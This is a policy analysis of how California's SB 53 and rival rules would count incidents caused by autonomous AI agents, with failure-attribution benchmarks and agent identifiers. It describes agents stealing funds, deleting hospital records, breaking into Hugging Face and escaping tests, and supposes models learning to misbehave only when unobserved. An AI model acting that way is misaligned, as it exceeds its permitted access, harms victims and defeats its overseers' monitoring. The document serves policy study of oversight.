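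Other measures divide the responsibility differently. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) considers which groups of actors could bring about an outcome. Here the planner could do so with either thief. A measure based only on the size of the smallest capable group gives all three agents 1/2, even though the planner belongs to both pairs. The paper proposes using the Shapley value instead, which is the share of all possible joining orders in which an agent's arrival makes the group capable. This gives the planner 2/3 and each thief 1/6.

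If the planner told the other agents that the transfers were authorised, only the planner's conduct resembles theft. The other developer's model still moved all the money, so on the literal reading of SB 53 that developer would have to report too. *VerifyMAS* (2026), a tool for debugging teams of agents, similarly does not attribute a failure to an agent that merely followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless its own action also contributed.

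A model that only supplies a tool is harder to classify. Suppose a coding model writes a program that steals passwords, and another company's agent uses it to take $2 billion. The coding model made little difference if the agent could have written the same program in ten minutes. But if the program used a flaw that only the coding model had found, the model's contribution was material, even though the agent carried out the theft.

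The same problem arises with a model that was supposed to stop the theft. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding faults in teams of agents, attributes a failure to the checking agent if that agent was supposed to catch an earlier mistake and missed it. By that rule, a fraud detector that approved the stolen transfers would be responsible for the loss. The rule makes sense for an engineer deciding what to repair, but SB 53 should probably not use it, because failing to prevent a theft is not usually contributing to it. The developer of a weak fraud detector would otherwise have to report thefts by other developers' agents.

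With many copies of one model, the result depends on whether the copies count separately. In the last row of the table, each of 1,000 agents takes $2 million and has responsibility of 1/500. But SB 53 concerns a developer's deployment of a model, not each running copy. If all the agents are copies of the same model, that model took the whole $2 billion and has responsibility 1. Copies should be counted together, because dividing a theft among more agents should not reduce the model's responsibility for it.

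### Modified open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and change it. SB 53's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification, so a developer that publishes the weights has deployed the model. Whether the original model materially contributed to a later theft depends on what the modification added. The original model supplied nearly all the ability if someone only removed its safeguards, but much less if they spent months training it to attack banks.

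The original developer might argue that the thief could have used any of a dozen similar models. This is a good argument under a but-for test, but the developers of the other eleven could have made the same argument if the thief had chosen their models.

SB 1047 had rules for attributing harm to one model among several. It covered "derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies with minor changes and copies combined with other software. A company that fine-tuned a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model.

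SB 53 has no separate category for derivatives, but fine-tuning counts towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that, under New York's matching definition, later training could push a model over the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The model passes the threshold, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer by how much computing power "the person has used" or intends to use. Neither company has used enough by itself, so this could be a frontier model without a frontier developer, and nobody would have to report what it did. A regulator could instead count the original training run towards the second company's total, which seems closer to the purpose of counting fine-tuning.

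### A crime in three pieces

Sometimes no agent does anything that would be a crime by itself. Suppose a shipping fund uses agents from three developers to sell shares in its fleet. One agent tracks the ships and records that most of them have sunk. Another writes to investors that the fleet is intact, because it is working from last year's list. A third collects $1.5 billion from those investors.

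A human who did all of this would be guilty of theft by false pretense. But the agent that had information about the sinkings did not pass it to the investors, the agent that wrote to them relied on the old list, and the agent that took the money had seen neither the letters nor the news of the sinkings. Three human clerks who did the same work with the same information would not be guilty of theft.

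The result therefore depends on whether the regulator imagines one human or three. SB 53 refers to "a frontier model" engaging in conduct, which suggests examining each model separately, although in California statutes the singular normally includes the plural. One court allowed a jury to add together what the Bank of New England's employees knew, which offers some support for imagining one human. But those employees all worked for one bank, and the three developers here may not even know of one another.

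Imagining three humans is the better starting point because it avoids treating a failure of communication as fraud. The answer should change if the agents were following a common plan. If the first agent hid the sinkings from the second so that the sale could go ahead, it would resemble a person who commits a crime through an innocent colleague.

### Experiments on finding the agent at fault

All these tests assume that investigators can find out what each agent did and what difference it made. Engineers face similar questions when a team of agents fails at an ordinary task, such as looking up and comparing facts online.

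*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying which agent caused a failure. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The researchers defined a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn failure into success, which is a but-for test. If there were several, they chose the earliest. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling the failures, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

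The researchers then asked language models to find the errors by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly splitting it in half and choosing the half they thought contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Methods have improved a great deal since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps how each step uses information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one example, an agent retrieved a correct table of films, but another left *Demon Slayer* out of its comparison, so the agents counted five films instead of six. DeFA correctly identified the second agent as responsible. On Who&When, it identified up to 72.3% of the responsible agents and 52.7% of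 the exact steps. The same language model found only 17.9% of the steps when it read each log at once, so most of the gain came from the method.

On 300 text logs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, DeFA found up to 80.3% of the faulty steps, and up to 85.4% of the agents at fault in the 89 logs where the researchers scored this. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's designers insert an error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run then fails. This gives better evidence of the cause than an expert's opinion. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the inserted errors can leave clues. In one part of the benchmark, no written reasoning follows the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. High scores on Who&When Pro may therefore overstate how well a method would do after a real incident.

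*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues against looking for a single culprit. Three experts independently labelled 289 logs, and they disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept writing code first, so they would disagree about where the work went wrong. Models matched the experts much better when allowed to give several answers.

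Under SB 53, a regulator mainly needs to know whose models contributed to the harm, so the weaker results on exact steps matter less. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports that every method tested was markedly better at finding the agent than the step.

The search for one decisive error is a more serious limitation. DeFA tests whether the task would have succeeded if one step had been correct and the agents had continued from there. In the $600 million example, correcting one theft would leave the other two, so no step would be decisive. The failures in these experiments were also honest, and the whole log was in one place. But agents that steal together may falsify their records, and each developer may hold only part of the evidence.

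### Logs and agent identifiers

After the clearing-house theft, each developer might see only its own agent's $600 million in its logs. All three could honestly conclude that the loss was below $1 billion and send no report. The clearing house would know the total but not whose models were involved.

An agent identifier, a label on each message or transaction that names the model and the company running it, could close this gap by showing victims which developers to contact. Under SB 53, members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES, so the clearing house could itself send Cal OES the total and the identifiers. Cal OES could then ask each developer for the matching logs.

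SB 1047 would have required developers, before releasing a model, to take reasonable care that its actions, and any critical harm they caused, could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to it. The duty also covered derivatives. Developers could have chosen their own method, such as identifiers or logs. Neither SB 53 nor the first RAISE Act has an equivalent duty.

Identifiers work only if agents cannot change them. At Hugging Face, one agent accidentally posted under another's name, and an agent could do the same deliberately to hide its identity. The software that connects the agent to the outside world should therefore attach the identifier and sign it cryptographically, so that others can detect a forgery. Someone who runs a modified open-weight model on their own computers could still remove the identifier. Banks could refuse transactions from agents without identifiers, but an agent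 that pretends to be a human customer would avoid that check.

An identifier also shows only which agent acted, so it would lead investigators to the three thieves but not to a planner that never contacted the clearing house. To find the planner, they would need logs of the messages between agents, with shared transaction numbers or accurate times so they could match one company's records to another's. A law could require developers and the companies that run agents to keep such logs for a set period and release them to a regulator after a large loss.

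### The two models at Hugging Face

OpenAI developed both models that broke into Hugging Face, so nobody had to divide responsibility for the incident between companies. SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". If the damage had passed $1 billion, OpenAI would have had to report it regardless of which model caused more of it.

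The causal tests would still help to show which model's risk assessment needed revising. GPT-5.6 Sol did little of the work, and the research model would probably have broken in without it, so Sol was probably not a but-for cause. But Sol's contribution would have been material if one Sol agent had found a login that hundreds of other agents then used. If Sol had belonged to another developer, that company would have needed OpenAI's logs to find out how much Sol had contributed.

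## Counting harm without comparing it to a crime

A safety law can count harm without comparing it to a crime. It could list outcomes, such as deaths, or events, such as a model escaping its developer's control. It could also cover any incident that would change what the public knows about the risks of AI. Under these approaches, a regulator mostly doesn't have to decide what an agent intended, although intent still matters in some of them.

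A hospital's AI agent deletes live medication records, guessing that they are a test copy, and 120 patients die. A bank's agent takes $2 billion of customers' deposits, knowing whose money it is. OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face and do little damage. Nobody is meaningfully overseeing any of these agents. SB 53's autonomous-conduct clause counts the theft. It probably doesn't count the deaths, because a person who killed through such a guess would rarely be guilty of murder. It doesn't count the intrusion because the harm is far too small.

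### Outcomes: the European Union's rules

The EU's 2024 AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

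In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how these developers can comply. The code sets deadlines for a first report and adds cybersecurity breaches to the act's four outcomes.

| What the model led to | Deadline after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
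| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of a model's weights out of the company | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

A developer that has signed the code must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the harm.

The hospital deletion clearly counts under these rules. The developer would have ten days to report it, whatever the agent believed about the records. A single death would have been enough. That low threshold is a separate choice from not comparing the harm to a crime. The deletion would still count if the EU required more than 50 deaths, and it probably still would not count in California if the state required only one.

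The EU definition also has no condition on human oversight. A cyberattack that a human hacker supervises from start to finish can count under the code but not under SB 53's clause.

Theft is harder for an outcome rule to handle. The bank theft probably counts as "serious harm to property", but the act does not define that term, and people and companies lose money for many lawful reasons. Suppose an agent that sets prices for a supermarket chain undercuts a rival, which loses $2 billion and goes bankrupt. The rival is as badly off as the bank's customers, but nobody stole from it. The EU rule can exclude this case because nothing malfunctioned, but a regulator then has to decide what the agent was supposed to do.

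Without the code, the Hugging Face intrusion might not have counted either, unless the agents exposed personal data in breach of EU privacy law. The code's item on cybersecurity breaches fits the intrusion much better. OpenAI, which signed the code, linked its agents to the breach on July 20, so a report would have been due by July 25. The company could have objected that the AI Act excludes testing of models that are not yet on the market. That description fits the research model that carried out most of the intrusion, but the objection is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling.

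American officials might eventually learn about some incidents from Europe. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows the Commission to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

### Events: the FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives. The bill, H.R. 9925, aims to set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that the sponsors took it from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act.

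The bill would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. It has four triggers:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit this.
- The developer loses control of a model.
- A catastrophic risk materialises.

SB 53 has the same four categories, but its versions of the first and third require death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, so if an engineer copied a model's weights onto a hard drive and sold them, the developer would have to report the theft even if no one had yet used the model to hurt people.

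The bill does not define loss of control. The most natural reading includes a model that breaks out of its test environment, which would make the Hugging Face intrusion reportable. The hospital agent is a harder case, because it worked where its operator had put it and nobody tried to stop it. Arnold and Llerena think "loss of control" and "deception" are both hard to define, and that whether an agent deceived anyone may depend on its intentions. An event rule can therefore raise the same problem about mental states as comparing the harm to a crime.

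The FRONTIER Act is not law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. If a later Congress revived and passed it, it would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models. Those rules cover most of the duties that SB 53's autonomous-conduct clause affects.

### Information: Arnold and Llerena's proposal

Arnold and Llerena would instead base reporting on which information is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. They suggest covering anything that is unexpected, indicates advanced abilities in dangerous areas such as biology and hacking, or demonstrates a failure of safety or security. Either loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary.

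The intrusion meets all three descriptions. Much of what made it important, such as hundreds of agents organising themselves on a message board, was unrelated to how much money Hugging Face lost. The proposal also suits internal testing. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI, but Arnold and Llerena want more attention given to models that only their developers can use, since these are often the most capable and may have the fewest safeguards.

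A rule based on how much a regulator can learn from an event could miss disasters of a familiar kind. Arnold and Llerena expect some types of event to become less important to report once people understand them well. A regulator would learn a great deal from the first hospital deletion but might learn very little from the fifth. Because the fifth might kill just as many people, a law of this kind would need a separate rule for deaths.

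It is also hard to know what would surprise someone else. An engineer who has watched agents escape from test environments all year may not be surprised by another escape, although the public would be. Arnold and Llerena propose letting an agency make narrow rules about what developers must report, and change those rules as the evidence changes. That would give developers fairer notice, but much of the definition would then be in regulations that nobody has written yet.

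### What OpenAI asked for, and what California did next

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it became the first major AI laboratory to ask California to strengthen the law, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). It asked the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It proposed defining a serious incident as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

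This definition fits the Hugging Face intrusion almost exactly but covers little else. The hospital agent bypassed no security, and the bank's agent used access that the bank had given it. Even an agent that broke into another bank might fall outside the definition if it took only money, because the wording also requires a risk to confidential information. The word "could" widens the definition a little, since it seems to include failed attempts.

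The duty to monitor is the more valuable part of the request, because a developer that only has to report what it notices has a reason not to look. The duty would also have applied to the July tests, when OpenAI left its reasoning monitor off.

Governor Newsom responded to the intrusion and similar incidents with an executive order on September 18. The order told state agencies to recommend how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The recommendations came out on November 18 and include wider incident reporting, state baseline safety standards and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Newsom had also recently signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern independent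 verification and AI auditors, not which incidents count.

On December 1, Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he would issue another order the following week so agencies could prepare for them. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that a new legislature takes office on December 7, so any special session will probably be up to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra. Becerra has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law, but SB 53's definition is unchanged for now.

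### The same three events under each rule

The table applies each approach to the three events. For the FRONTIER Act, it uses only the loss-of-control trigger, which does not depend on the amount of harm.

| Rule | Hospital deletion, 120 deaths | Bank theft, $2 billion | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's autonomous-conduct clause | Probably does not count | Counts | Does not count |
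| EU act and code | Counts | Probably counts | Probably counts |
| FRONTIER Act, loss of control | Open to argument | Probably counts | Probably counts |
| Arnold and Llerena's proposal | Probably counts | Counts | Counts |
| OpenAI's proposal | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |

None of the alternatives handles the bank theft better than SB 53's clause does. They do better on the hospital deletion and the intrusion, which the clause excludes for different reasons. The crime comparison rules out the hospital deletion, while the intrusion counts as a cyberattack under SB 53 and is excluded only because it is too small. California could therefore make intrusions reportable by lowering a threshold, without changing the list of crimes.

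### What the crime comparison does better

Comparing an AI system's conduct to a crime separates wrongdoing from ordinary malfunction, which matters most when the threshold of harm is low. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose because an AI-written summary misplaced a decimal point, and the patient dies. The summary led to the death at least indirectly, so the case could count under the EU definition, as could one in which an agent altered the dose to free a bed. A regulator would want to know about both, but the misplaced decimal calls for better checking, while the altered dose suggests that every copy of the model may be dangerous.

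Comparing harm to a crime also uses categories that people already understand. The bank's agent took property without consent, which is theft, while the supermarket's agent competed for customers. If an agent threatened to publish a hospital's patient files and the hospital paid, the concept of extortion would explain why the payment was wrong even though the hospital chose to make it. An outcome rule would record a transfer of money, and the regulator would still have to explain why it was a harm. Courts have spent centuries on questions like these, but "loss of control" has no comparable history, and each developer may read it differently.

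These are good reasons to keep the comparison somewhere in the law, but the law could do so without requiring a developer to complete it before sending a report. Arnold and Llerena suggest wide categories for brief reports and narrow ones for more demanding disclosures. Under such a law, each of the three events would lead to a short notice, and the crime comparison would help decide which needed a full investigation.

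### Objections to wider rules

The most common worry is the volume of reports. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If 30,000 of these had to be reported separately in a year, a state office would receive more than 80 a day. Ten days before that story, OpenAI had publicly disclosed six new safety incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A useful reporting rule would produce a number between these two, and that number depends heavily on how the law defines an incident.

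Arnold and Llerena reply that most incidents do not need an urgent report of their own. Developers could combine many small events in periodic reports and keep rapid notices for the few that require help from law enforcement. An agency could also stop asking for reports on types of events it already understands. This seems to be enough for minor escapes, as long as someone in the agency has the time and skill to find the serious ones. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape California's system for years.

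Another objection is that reporting duties punish developers for testing their models. A company that runs hard tests will find more failures, and look worse on paper, than one that runs easy tests. Arnold and Llerena accept that a badly designed law could have this effect, particularly if it ties duties to risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for them. They propose setting that minimum and letting companies report anonymously. Anonymity would work for routine failures but not for an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, where the victim needs to know whose agents were responsible.

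Developers might also train their models in ways that reduce reports without reducing danger. If a company must report every escape from a test environment, it has a strong incentive to train its models to stop escaping. A model may learn to stop trying, or to try only when nobody is likely to notice, and a regulator who counts reports would see the same improvement in both cases. The crime comparison has this weakness too, since a theft that nobody detects produces no report under any definition.

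Another concern, mainly about OpenAI's proposal, is cost. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that monitoring requirements could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies, though he also thinks the protections may be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom a year earlier that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". The problem is smaller if the duty applies only to frontier models, because a company that can afford to train one can probably afford to monitor it. A legislature could also limit the most expensive duties to developers above SB 53's revenue threshold.

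A wider definition will still leave out any harm that developers don't notice. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Even a 72-hour deadline would not have started until OpenAI realised that the agents at Hugging Face were its own.
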